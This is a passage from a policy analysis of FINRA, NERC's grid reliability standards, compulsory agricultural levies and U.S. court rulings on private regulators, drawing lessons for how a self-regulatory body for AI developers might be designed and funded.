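A broker that chose SECO faced much the same requirements and charges as an NASD member, so it had less chance to free-ride than the fifth developer in the earlier example. By 1983 only 12 per cent of eligible firms used SECO. According to the SEC's annual report, its staff had shrunk by 3 per cent over two years and were supervising and inspecting about 600 SECO firms (SEC 1984).

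Shad asked Congress to abolish SECO. He said his staff were duplicating the NASD's work and would need more money to supervise both groups of firms equally. Most insurance companies had joined the NASD by then and no longer feared it. He also argued that self-regulators were better at setting ethical standards and could oversee some conduct that the SEC couldn't reach or couldn't police efficiently.

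Shad's argument was mostly administrative. The government was running a second inspectorate for a shrinking minority of brokers. He did not claim that SECO brokers had cheated more customers than NASD members had, and he did not compare their records. The NASD had made switching easier by waiving joining fees and most qualification exams, and the three largest SECO firms had already decided to move.

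Congress made membership compulsory in June 1983, and the requirement took effect six months later. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-38* (1983), a registered broker or dealer may not trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on an exchange it belongs to. The SEC can grant exemptions. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a new firm's SEC registration takes effect only once it has met this membership requirement.

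Because brokers must belong to the self-regulator, the threat of expulsion deters them in a way that it never deterred chemical companies. Suppose that the code and the inspectors stay the same, but the chemical company in the earlier example, which got 7.5 by obeying the code and 9 by ignoring it, now has to close if it is expelled and gets nothing. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, a firm that ignores the code can expect 9 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 7.5 whenever *p* is greater than one in six.

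### The one-minute rule

With limited exceptions, FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). FINRA's board, which includes member firms and public representatives, first approves a proposed rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

In one recent example, FINRA wanted to cut the time firms have to report many bond trades from 15 minutes to one, which would let other investors see prices sooner. The SEC approved the change in September 2024, and the American Securities Association, an industry group, challenged it in a federal appeals court. The SEC later approved a revised plan that met most of the group's objections, and the court dismissed the case in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Securities Group Drops Challenge Over One-Minute Trade Reporting*, 2025).

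FINRA therefore never enforced the original one-minute rule. When a reporting rule does take effect, FINRA can easily detect violations, because the reports go to a system it runs and it can see a late one without sending an inspector. FINRA can settle with the firm or bring charges before a hearing panel, which may include people from other member firms. The panel can impose a fine, a suspension or, for serious misconduct, expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. The firm can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

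FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, or about three for every ten firms, choosing firms according to risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a particular concern. The penalties that year fell mostly on individuals:

| Penalty in 2025 | Individuals | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 235 | 4 |
| Barred or expelled | 187 | 1 |

FINRA also referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or the police. FINRA's power over individuals is useful because a firm may survive losing a dishonest broker, and a broker whom FINRA bars can't take the same job at another member firm.

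### The trading firms that stayed outside

Compulsory membership still had a gap. Decades ago, when most exchange members worked on the floor of a single exchange, the SEC exempted those who did a little trading elsewhere on their own account. High-speed trading firms later used this exemption to trade across many markets without joining FINRA. By April 2023 it covered 64 firms, according to SEC commissioner Peirce (2023). In remarks published by CCH, SEC chair Gary Gensler said some of them traded hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of securities a month.

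These firms had no customers, and both their exchanges and the SEC could discipline them. But FINRA's rules did not apply to them. In the market for US government bonds, for example, an exempt firm didn't have to report its trades to FINRA, which learned of them only if the firm on the other side was a member. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) narrowed the exemption and gave firms until September 2024 to comply. The SEC had first proposed narrowing it in 2015.

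Two commissioners dissented. In *Statement on Final Rule Regarding Exemption for Certain Exchange Members*, Uyeda (2023) objected that the SEC had offered almost no evidence that FINRA would supervise these firms better than their exchanges did. The SEC had called the expected benefits "largely qualitative". It had relied heavily on FINRA's submission, although FINRA stood to gain fees from the new members. Uyeda added that the SEC could have closed the reporting gap by making reports a condition of the exemption.

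His last point is persuasive on bond trades, since a narrower rule would have fixed that problem at lower cost. The wider dispute is harder to settle. The SEC acknowledged that outsiders had lower regulatory costs, which might give them an advantage over FINRA members. Uyeda worried that raising those costs would make trading more expensive for everybody. A member competing with an exempt firm would more likely think its rival had escaped the common rules.

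### Fees, fines and a surplus

FINRA charges its members mainly according to their revenue, the number of people they register and the volume of their trading. Firms also pay for particular services, such as registration and qualification exams. FINRA budgeted for the following in 2026:

| 2026 budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, mainly on revenue, headcount and trading | $1,089.2 million |
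| Fees for services to firms and others | $420.3 million |
| Contract work, mainly for exchanges | $113.9 million |
| **Total operating revenue** | **$1,623.4 million** |
| Operating expenses | $1,224.1 million |
| Projects, such as new technology | $140.0 million |
| One-time costs | $94.2 million |
| Addition to reserves | $165.2 million |

The regulatory fees average about $340,000 per firm, but they vary widely between small local brokers and the largest Wall Street banks. FINRA can't raise fees on its own authority, because it must file any change with the SEC. A firm that wants to stay in business can't avoid the fees by resigning, and its rivals pay under the same fee schedule. Competition therefore doesn't push the fees down as it did the Gas Research Institute's surcharge.

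Fines are a more awkward source of money, because a regulator that lives on fines has a reason to look for offences. FINRA imposed $74.2 million of them in 2025. It keeps them in a separate account, draws up its operating budget as if there would be none, and doesn't base staff pay on them. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its board or finance committee may approve their use for only four purposes:

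- one-off projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low.

FINRA's finances aren't completely separate from its fines. In 2025 it spent $84.9 million on things that fines could pay for, but fines fell $10.7 million short, and it covered the difference from reserves and surplus income that it could have kept if it had collected more fines. The temptation to fine more is probably small at present, since FINRA had enough money to approve $150 million in rebates to its members out of fees for 2024 and 2025.

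### Repeat offenders and missed frauds

FINRA requires advisers to disclose customer complaints and disciplinary events, and it publishes much of this on a free website called BrokerCheck. Three economists used the records to build a database of 1.2 million financial advisers who worked in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. At some of the largest firms the share with a record was above 15 per cent. It reached 20 per cent at Oppenheimer, according to Chicago Booth's *Does your financial adviser specialize in misconduct?*

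About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. In a draft of the study, Egan and colleagues reported that 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services, and PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* says they did so within a year. Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs and about 22 found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. Advisers with a past offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one.

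These figures are bad for an industry with compulsory membership, an examination programme and a public register. They don't show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA, because the study had no comparison group of American advisers under a different system. A settled complaint may also be less serious than a proven fraud. But FINRA had the records and could have used them to restrict more of the people most likely to offend again. In 2025 it barred or suspended about one in every 1,500 registered people.

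FINRA's worst known failures of detection came to light in 2008 and 2009. Bernard Madoff had run a huge Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with new investors' money, and the financier R. Allen Stanford had run another, worth $7.2 billion. FINRA or the NASD had examined Madoff's broker-dealer at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The examiners reviewed areas such as the firm's finances, controls and trading, but the fraud was in another part of the business, where Madoff managed clients' money.

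FINRA had less of an excuse in Stanford's case, because it had authority over his brokerage. A committee appointed by FINRA's board found that FINRA had missed many early warnings, according to InvestmentNews' *Is Schapiro the right person to reform the SEC?* Investment Executive reported that the committee recommended making fraud detection a core part of examinations and ending FINRA's "near-total reliance" on data from the firms it was examining.

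Direct government regulation did no better with Madoff. The SEC's examiners also failed to get independent data on the trades he claimed to have made. A review for the agency's inspector general (SEC (2009)) concluded that with such data they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. Both sets of examiners relied too much on what the firm gave them, even though they had legal powers that no AI safety body has.

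### Expertise and capture

FINRA defends self-regulation first by pointing to its members' expertise. Member firms advise it on rules and sit on its committees, and FINRA says their help produces better-informed regulation at no cost to taxpayers. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) adds that contact with the industry lets the regulator adapt quickly to changing markets.

Taxpayers do save money, though customers presumably pay some of the fees through their brokers' charges. FINRA also processes an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, which individual firms could hardly manage separately. The claim of speed is less convincing, because fifteen months after the SEC approved the one-minute reporting rule, the industry had secured a less strict version.

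Critics describe these same contacts with the industry as capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Members help to govern FINRA, suggest changes to its rules and sometimes judge one another. Its disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA was also cutting its budgeted operating expenses by about 10 per cent and returning money to its members.

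That combination doesn't prove capture, though it looks bad. FINRA has expanded a programme that resolves problems informally, so the fall in formal cases may partly reflect a change of method. Its rebates followed a rise in trading and industry revenue, which brought in more fees than it had expected. Outsiders can't tell leniency from efficiency without knowing how many violations FINRA found and let go.

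The SEC can do some of that checking by re-examining brokers after a self-regulator has visited them. In the 1980s it found hundreds of violations that self-regulators had missed, according to *Securities Regulation* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress also oversees FINRA, and GAO reviews how well the SEC supervises FINRA. The remaining weakness is that members can't switch to a competing association, because FINRA is the only general one. Uyeda called this a monopoly, and Alpine Securities v. FINRA has raised the question of whether a private body may hold such power at all.

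### What an AI body would lack

An AI standards body could use contracts to set up committees, examiners and a fee schedule like FINRA's. But without a statute, it couldn't require developers to join or prevent expelled members from selling their models. It would have to attract members with benefits, as the Frontier Model Forum does, and any member facing a heavy penalty could resign.

It would also have no claim on companies that refused to pay, or power to bar a reckless executive from working for another developer. Contracts could give its examiners access to a company's records, but only while the company remained a member. It would have no equivalent of the SEC to approve its rules, review its penalties and take over when it failed. Companies that disliked a decision could argue that their competitors had written the rule to hurt them, and there would be no public authority to settle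 the dispute.

Even if a statute supplied all of these powers, an AI body could still depend on each member's fees far more than FINRA does. FINRA loses little income when it expels a typical member. If six developers paid equal shares of an AI body's budget, it would lose a sixth of its money by expelling one of them. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring large reserves or by making developers owe a fee even while suspended.

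Examiners would also need new ways to check what developers told them. FINRA can often compare the buyer's report of a bond trade with the seller's, but a safety test that a developer runs on its own unreleased model has no second party. An examiner who relied on the developer's account would repeat the mistake that let Madoff's invented trades go undetected.

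## Electricity grids: voluntary reliability standards made mandatory

For nearly 40 years, North American power companies ran the grid under standards that nobody could enforce. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the private body that writes those standards, can now fine American companies that break them, including non-members. Since 2007, the standards have applied directly to the companies that use, own or operate the high-voltage grid, whereas FINRA's rules reach brokers because the law makes them join.

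The industry set up NERC in 1968 because of the same 1965 blackout that led to EPRI. Power companies had good reason to cooperate, because electricity flows along every path open to it, so a fault on one company's lines can overload a neighbour's within seconds. NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of the companies, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

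By 2003, ten regional councils funded NERC, and their members supplied virtually all the electricity in the United States and Canada. But NERC had no equivalent of the licensing agency and the insurer that backed INPO's nuclear inspectors.

NERC's central rule required each company to run its part of the grid so that it would keep working after the sudden loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to prepare for another.

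### An afternoon in Ohio

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some places in the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility group FirstEnergy. The day was hot, but demand there was below the record. Investigators calculated that at 3:05 p.m. the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345,000-volt lines. Heavily loaded lines heat up and sag, and these sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall.

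FirstEnergy's operators could have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but they didn't know how bad things were. The company's computers had begun to fail at 2:14 p.m., and the control room had lost its alarms. FirstEnergy had no back-up tools for monitoring its lines, and no procedure to ensure operators knew when their tools had stopped working.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was supposed to monitor the wider region, was working from out-of-date information. It also lacked the authority to give FirstEnergy orders, because FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The task force thought MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

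NERC identified seven violations of its standards. Two other failures that the task force found were not on NERC's list:

| Failure | Responsible | Listed as a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not make the grid safe within 30 minutes of losing the first line | FirstEnergy | Yes |
| Did not warn neighbouring companies of the emergency | FirstEnergy | Yes |
| Did not use its software to assess the state of the grid | FirstEnergy | Yes |
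| Had monitoring equipment that failed to alert operators | FirstEnergy | Yes |
| Did not warn other regional coordinators | MISO | Yes |
| Used old data to supervise a live grid | MISO | Yes |
| Had no joint procedure for trouble near their shared boundary | MISO and PJM, a neighbouring coordinator | Yes |
| Let trees grow into the path of its lines | FirstEnergy | No |
| Did not check whether FirstEnergy's voltage limits were adequate | The regional council | No |

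Overgrown trees were the common cause of the line failures, but NERC's standards did not specifically require companies to trim them. The task force argued that a more general rule on keeping lines fit for their rated load implied this requirement. Even with the power to penalise companies, an inspector would have had trouble enforcing a requirement that was only implied.

The companies had written the standards that way themselves. NERC made decisions by a vote of its members, so the task force held the industry at least as responsible as NERC for vague or lenient rules. Regional councils varied in how thoroughly they audited companies, and a company that failed an audit didn't have to fix anything. NERC also had no effective way to track whether anyone acted on the lessons of earlier blackouts. That omission looks worse because the causes in 2003 were "strikingly similar" to those of previous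 outages, according to a finding quoted in ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

FirstEnergy also bore only part of the harm caused by its neglect. Peak demand in its Ohio area that day was 12,165 megawatts, and the blackout affected 61,800 megawatts, so at least four-fifths of the lost demand was elsewhere, even if every customer in that area lost power. A utility could therefore keep the money it saved on tree trimming while its neighbours shared the risk of a blackout.

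Peer pressure might have made up for this among stable local monopolies. But by 2003 many states and regions had separated power generation from transmission and opened parts of the business to competition. The task force wrote that people in the field generally recognised the voluntary system as inadequate to these new conditions. It concluded that clear, compulsory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. The standards had to be clear as well as compulsory because NERC's existing rules did not cover trees, and even a large fine for breaking those rules would not have fixed that.

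### How section 215 works

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act became law in August 2005. It left the drafting of standards to a private body and gave FERC, the federal energy regulator, the final decision. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* sets out the procedure:

1. FERC certifies a single private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. The organisation must be independent of the companies it oversees, but its rules must give them fair representation in choosing its directors.
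2. The organisation drafts a standard. It must give public notice, invite comments and balance the interests of those involved.
3. FERC approves the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves, it must send the standard back. It can also order the organisation to submit a standard on a particular subject.
4. Once an approved standard takes effect, every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system must comply.
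5. The organisation can penalise a violator after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. The penalty takes effect no sooner than 31 days after the organisation files it with FERC, which can change it or set it aside.

FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

A power company can no longer avoid the rules by resigning its membership, as a chemical maker can. An approved standard would have bound FirstEnergy even though it hadn't signed the MISO agreement. FERC can also penalise companies directly, or act against NERC if NERC doesn't enforce the rules. This supervision is useful legally as well as practically, because other private rule-makers have faced constitutional challenges.

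FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. This distinction is sensible because utility engineers probably know more than FERC about how a transformer fails, but large utilities could write a needlessly expensive standard to burden smaller rivals.

The law doesn't cover local distribution lines, Alaska or Hawaii, and it doesn't let NERC or FERC order new power stations or transmission lines. Congress also can't bind Canadian companies, although they share the same grid. In the law, Congress urged the president to negotiate agreements with Canada and Mexico, and left compliance in those countries to their own authorities.

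### What a violation costs

In January 2025, FERC raised the maximum penalty under the Federal Power Act from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the Federal Register. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed that maximum in August 2026. In one of the largest cases, Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million to settle an investigation of a 2008 blackout in southern Florida.

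At today's maximum penalty, FirstEnergy's four violations would have cost it about $6.3 million if each had lasted a single day, less than 0.2 per cent of the lowest estimate of the blackout damage. Penalties of this size can't cover the damage from a blackout, but they can still deter violations if they make obeying the standard cheaper than breaking it, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment.

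Because penalties accrue daily, a violation that lasts a year could in theory cost $578 million. The maximum is therefore the greatest threat to a company that neglects something for a long time, such as tree maintenance, which now has its own standard. Actual penalties are likely to be far lower, because the law requires them to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

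### A charge on everyone's electricity

The 2004 inquiry had recommended that NERC be funded in a way that made it independent of the companies it oversaw, so Section 215 spreads the cost among electricity users. NERC and six regional bodies that share its work charge the companies that supply customers, and those companies pass the charge on. Because customers can't escape the charge by changing supplier, it avoids the problem that ended the Gas Research Institute's surcharge.

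Several bodies must approve the budgets each year. For MRO, the regional body in the Midwest, its own board votes first, followed by NERC's board and then FERC, according to MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026). In 2023 FERC took eight weeks to approve the package, according to its *Order Accepting 2024 Business Plans and Budgets* (2023). The American Public Power Association reported that for 2026, the combined budget of NERC, the regional bodies and a western advisory body rose by 5.2 per cent, and their charges by 6.9 per cent. WECC, the regional body for the West, announced that FERC accepted the NERC and regional budgets on October 30.

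NERC's own charges are growing faster. Its draft 2027 budget would raise them by 10.3 per cent a year until 2029, when they would reach $153 million, compared with $78 million in 2022. These figures come from the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), filed jointly with two other groups of utilities. They imply charges of about $126 million in 2027, or 33 cents for each of the roughly 380 million people in the United States and Canada, not counting the regional bodies' charges.

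The utilities accepted that NERC might need more money, but asked it to keep the yearly increase just below 10 per cent, check whether others were already doing some of its work, and tie major spending to measurable results. NERC had turned down their 2024 request to make affordability part of its long-term strategy. A compulsory charge gives NERC a secure income, but customers who think it spends too much can't stop paying, so FERC has to negotiate the budget on their behalf.

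### Has the grid become more reliable?

North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but this is only limited evidence that mandatory standards work. The major north-eastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart, and NERC's standards were voluntary for most of that time. The mandatory standards also took effect for all companies at once, so there is no exempt group for comparison.

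FERC, NERC and the regional bodies found no significant disruptions to the bulk power system during two severe storms in early 2026, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026). Power stations failed about as much as in the cold weather of January 2025, but less than in earlier storms. The reviewers gave some of the credit to NERC's cold-weather standards and some to better preparation and emergency orders from the Department of Energy that made extra power available, but they could not separate these effects. FERC and NERC were also judging standards that NERC had written and FERC had approved. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that repeated problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

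NERC's outlook for the summer of 2026 also improved, with three regions at elevated risk compared with six the year before, but its standards had little to do with this. National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026) attributes the improvement largely to more than 58 gigawatts of new generating capacity, which NERC has no power to order. NERC's director of reliability assessments warned against concluding that overall risk was falling.

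The strongest evidence against the system is the Texas blackout of February 2021. Nearly 14 years after standards became compulsory, a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses. A freeze had already caused widespread power cuts in Texas in 2011, but the first binding standards on preparing power stations for cold weather did not take effect until 2023.

### Slow standards, written by the industry

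The Texas delay fits an older complaint about slow standard-setting. In 2004 the joint inquiry found that NERC and the industry had known some standards were too vague and had been slow to fix them, and it called NERC's new drafting process lengthy. Section 215 let FERC demand a standard, but the companies that must obey it still help write it, and FERC still can't rewrite a draft it dislikes.

Data centres have recently tested this arrangement. NERC had documented several disturbances in which data centres caused or worsened grid instability. It told FERC that quick action might be necessary, and it had a plan for deciding which large power users to register. FERC agreed about the danger but wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. In July 2026, FERC gave NERC until December 31 to submit revised standards and a rule requiring data centre operators to register, according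 to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

The order is encouraging in that FERC could extend the rules to a new kind of business without a new law from Congress. But even though the existing law already covered every "user" of the bulk power system, someone still had to identify the users and write standards that fitted them.

NERC in effect conceded part of the complaint about speed in 2025, when it put a task force to work on modernising its drafting process. It defends industry involvement on the grounds of expertise, which the statute also recognises. A badly designed rule could itself cause a power cut, and the people who run the equipment are likely to spot the flaw first. FERC can add its own demands when it approves the standards they draft. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American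 Power Grid* reported that in March 2026 FERC approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards but told NERC to monitor companies that used alternative safeguards. This power seems a reasonable check on leniency, but it does less to prevent delay, because FERC usually has to wait for a draft before it can object.

### Why Congress could act

Congress passed the law just under two years after the blackout, but the idea was older. A task force advising the US energy secretary had examined reliability in a competitive industry in 1998, and two federal reports covered the subject in 2001 and 2002. A bill was already before Congress when the 2003 inquiry reported. The blackout, which affected 50 million people while the standards were still voluntary, gave legislators an urgent reason to pass it.

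NERC and many other electricity organisations also wanted the law. A careful utility stood to gain, since it was already paying to meet the standards but could still lose power because of a careless neighbour. Legislators had less reason to fear that compulsory standards would be unworkable because the industry's main reliability body was asking for enforcement.

The standards already existed, and companies had spent decades planning and training staff around them, so Congress didn't have to decide how much spare capacity a grid needs or how quickly an operator must respond. It could leave such questions to NERC and FERC and legislate only on who would approve the standards and punish violations.

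Some AI developers have also asked for binding rules, but they have much less in writing that a law could adopt. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak framework rates weaknesses but doesn't set a level that developers must not exceed. NERC's standards had gaps in 2003, but they included requirements as definite as a 30-minute deadline, so NERC could identify which companies had broken which rules.

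## Compulsory levies and private rule-makers in court

American power companies must follow NERC's standards whether or not they belong to it, and their customers pay for its work. Congress has put other industries under similar arrangements, which some people in those industries have challenged in court. Farmers objected to compulsory payments for advertising, and racehorse owners and a stockbroker objected to private bodies that could punish them. A law that forced AI developers to pay into a research fund or obey a private standards body would probably meet the same objections.

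### A dollar a head

A compulsory levy is a payment that the law requires from every firm in an industry. Under a 1985 American law, anyone who sells cattle must pay $1 per animal, even if they think the money is wasted, and importers pay an equivalent amount. The levy funds research and advertising, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner". Milk, pork, eggs and cotton have similar levies.

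The legal trouble came from the advertising. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and it also limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they reject. A grower who has spent years persuading shoppers that its peaches are better than other peaches may not want to fund a campaign for peaches in general. The Supreme Court ruled on three such levies in eight years:

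| Case | Levy | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman v. Wileman Brothers (1997) | Californian peaches, plums and nectarines | Upheld, 5–4 | Advertising was part of a wider scheme of market regulation |
| United States v. United Foods (2001) | Mushrooms, up to 1 cent a pound | Advertising levy struck down, 6–3 | Advertising was the main purpose, with no wider scheme |
| Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association (2005) | Beef, $1 a head | Upheld, 6–3 | The advertisements were the government's own speech |

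The fruit growers in Glickman worked under federal orders that set common standards for their produce and exempted some of their joint activity from antitrust law. The Court reasoned that if the government could bind growers together this closely, it could also make them share the cost of advertising. Mushroom growers were much freer to compete, and nearly all of their levy paid for advertising. Oddly, the growers with more commercial freedom also got more protection from the levy.

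Opponents of the beef levy then relied on the mushroom case and lost. In Johanns, the government argued that the advertisements were its own message, a defence it had raised too late in United Foods. Congress and the agriculture department had set the overall message, and officials had the final say over every advertisement. The Court treated the ranchers like taxpayers, who can't refuse to pay just because they dislike what the government says. The dissenters objected that viewers wouldn't know the government was speaking, because the advertisements credited America's beef producers.

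None of these decisions struck down a levy for research. Paying for an experiment isn't in itself paying for someone else's message, so a levy confined to research would be easier to defend. But a fund for AI safety research might also publish a report urging Congress to license models. In Janus v. AFSCME (2018), the Supreme Court held that governments can't make their employees pay fees to a union they haven't joined, partly because the union's bargaining involves matters of public concern. A developer that had to pay for policy advocacy would surely cite that case.

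The defence that saved the beef levy would work badly for a research fund, because requiring an official to approve every word of a safety study would make the levy easier to defend in court but the study harder to believe. Congress could instead limit the levy to tests, methods and data, and leave advocacy to organisations with voluntary funding. It could also tax the developers and pay for the research out of the federal budget, though the fund would then have to compete for money every year.

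### Charging non-members in the EU

The European Union has a more general way to make farmers follow, and pay for, rules they never agreed to. Under Article 164 of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main law on agricultural markets, a member state may extend a recognised organisation's rules to non-members for a limited period, if the organisation requests it and represents enough of the trade in the area concerned.

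The organisation may be a producer organisation or an interbranch organisation, which brings farmers together with processors or traders. In general it must account for at least two thirds of the volume of production, trade or processing, but the threshold is 60 per cent for producer organisations in fruit and vegetables. A producer organisation in any sector must also include more than half of the producers.

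Suppose that five large dairy farms produce 70 per cent of the milk in an area with 100 farms. Their organisation passes the volume test, but it can't have its rules extended until at least 46 more farms join. The headcount test prevents a few big producers from writing the rules for everybody else. (Interbranch organisations don't have to pass it.)

Only certain kinds of rule qualify, including market reporting, stricter production standards, standard contracts, environmental protection and research. The rules may not fix prices or quotas, or damage other operators.

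Article 165 lets the state require non-members to pay all or part of what members pay, if the non-members benefit from the extended activities and those activities serve the general economic interest of the sector. The state must first consult those affected, and the charge may cover only the costs that the activities directly cause. If each member pays €10 a tonne, of which €8 funds research under the extended rules and €2 funds the organisation's lobbying, a non-member owes at most €8 a tonne.

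In its Doux Élevage judgment of May 2013, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a charge of this kind was not state aid, meaning support from public resources that governments must usually clear with the European Commission first. France had extended an agreement by the turkey industry's interbranch organisation, so that all turkey producers owed a contribution towards activities such as promotion and research. The poultry company Doux Élevage and a farm cooperative argued that this was unlawful aid. The court rejected their argument because the money came from private businesses and stayed in private hands, and the French authorities couldn't direct it towards their own policies. The case arose under French law and came before the 2013 regulation, but its reasoning also helps organisations that collect charges under Article 165.

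Government control therefore has opposite effects in the two systems. The American beef levy survived its court challenge because officials controlled what it paid for, while the French levy escaped the state-aid rules because officials did not control the spending. A single fund collecting compulsory payments from AI developers in the United States and Europe would have trouble satisfying both courts with one structure, at least if it paid for public campaigns.

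Regulation 1308/2013 applies only to farm products, and the EU's code of practice for AI models is voluntary. If the EU copied the farm rules for AI, a few companies could easily meet a volume threshold, because they hold most of the market. Smaller developers would need something like the headcount test for protection, or a regulator willing to refuse an extension that mainly hurt them.

### From coal boards to a telephone fund

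American courts have been suspicious of this kind of arrangement since the 1930s. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution bars government from giving a private body unsupervised regulatory power. The doctrine's modern form comes largely from two disputes over coal.

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let some coal companies set terms for the rest. If producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement applied throughout the industry. Minimum wages worked similarly within each district. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." The Court objected that private companies were regulating others in the same business, whose interests might conflict with their own.

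The threshold is almost the same as the one the EU now uses for farmers. But an EU member state decides whether to extend an organisation's rules, while an agreement that met the coal act's threshold took effect without any official approving its terms.

Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers could propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, disapprove or change. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the two coal cases still define the basic doctrine. In United States v. Frame (1989), a federal appeals court upheld the beef levy on similar grounds, because the agriculture secretary supervised the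 people who ran it.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject on June 27, 2025, in FCC v. Consumers' Research. The law requires telecommunications carriers to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service, mainly in rural and poor areas. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had appointed a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), to run the fund.

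Each quarter, USAC estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenue, and the FCC uses those estimates to set a contribution rate. As a hypothetical example, if the fund needed $2 billion and carriers expected $8 billion in relevant revenue, the rate would be 25 per cent. A carrier with $40 million of that revenue would owe $10 million.

The challengers objected that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had passed some of that power to a private company. The Court rejected both objections by six votes to three. It held that Congress had set real limits on the amount by defining what the fund was for and requiring contributions to be "sufficient" for that purpose, which ruled out collecting more than the purpose needed. Congress didn't have to state a maximum in dollars, which seems right, since a cap of several trillion dollars would satisfy such a requirement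 without restraining anybody.

USAC, the private company, made no policy. The Court pointed out that the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could revise its projections. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped USAC's work, but the Court said the FCC's approval was enough "regardless of how freely given." An agency that accepts every proposal therefore still meets the test, but it gives the firms concerned very little protection.

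The fund faces a new legal problem. On October 15, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside the contribution rate for the last quarter of 2025. Judge Clement (2026), in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that the FCC had violated the Government Corporation Control Act by creating USAC without specific authorisation from Congress. The court didn't decide the constitutional objections. The ruling suggests that an agency would need such authorisation before it could set up a private AI safety corporation and rely on it to calculate a compulsory charge.

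### A private police force for horse racing

Whereas USAC did accounting, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, also a private non-profit, writes rules, searches barns and bans people from their profession. In 2020, Congress gave it national responsibility for doping control, medication and track safety in thoroughbred racing. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others in the sport must register with it and obey its rules.

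Four of the Authority's nine board members come from the racing industry and five from outside. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, supervises the Authority. The Authority sends its proposed rules to the FTC, which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to decide whether to approve them. The FTC also approves the Authority's budget. It approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none after inviting public comment.

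The Authority can issue subpoenas, investigate, fine and suspend people, and ask a federal court for an injunction against someone who is breaking the rules or about to. It contracts out the anti-doping work to another private body. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 rulings.

Racehorse owners' associations and several states sued. The Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas and Louisiana, issued the first major ruling in November 2022. At the time, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The court held that this put the private body above the agency, and struck the act down.

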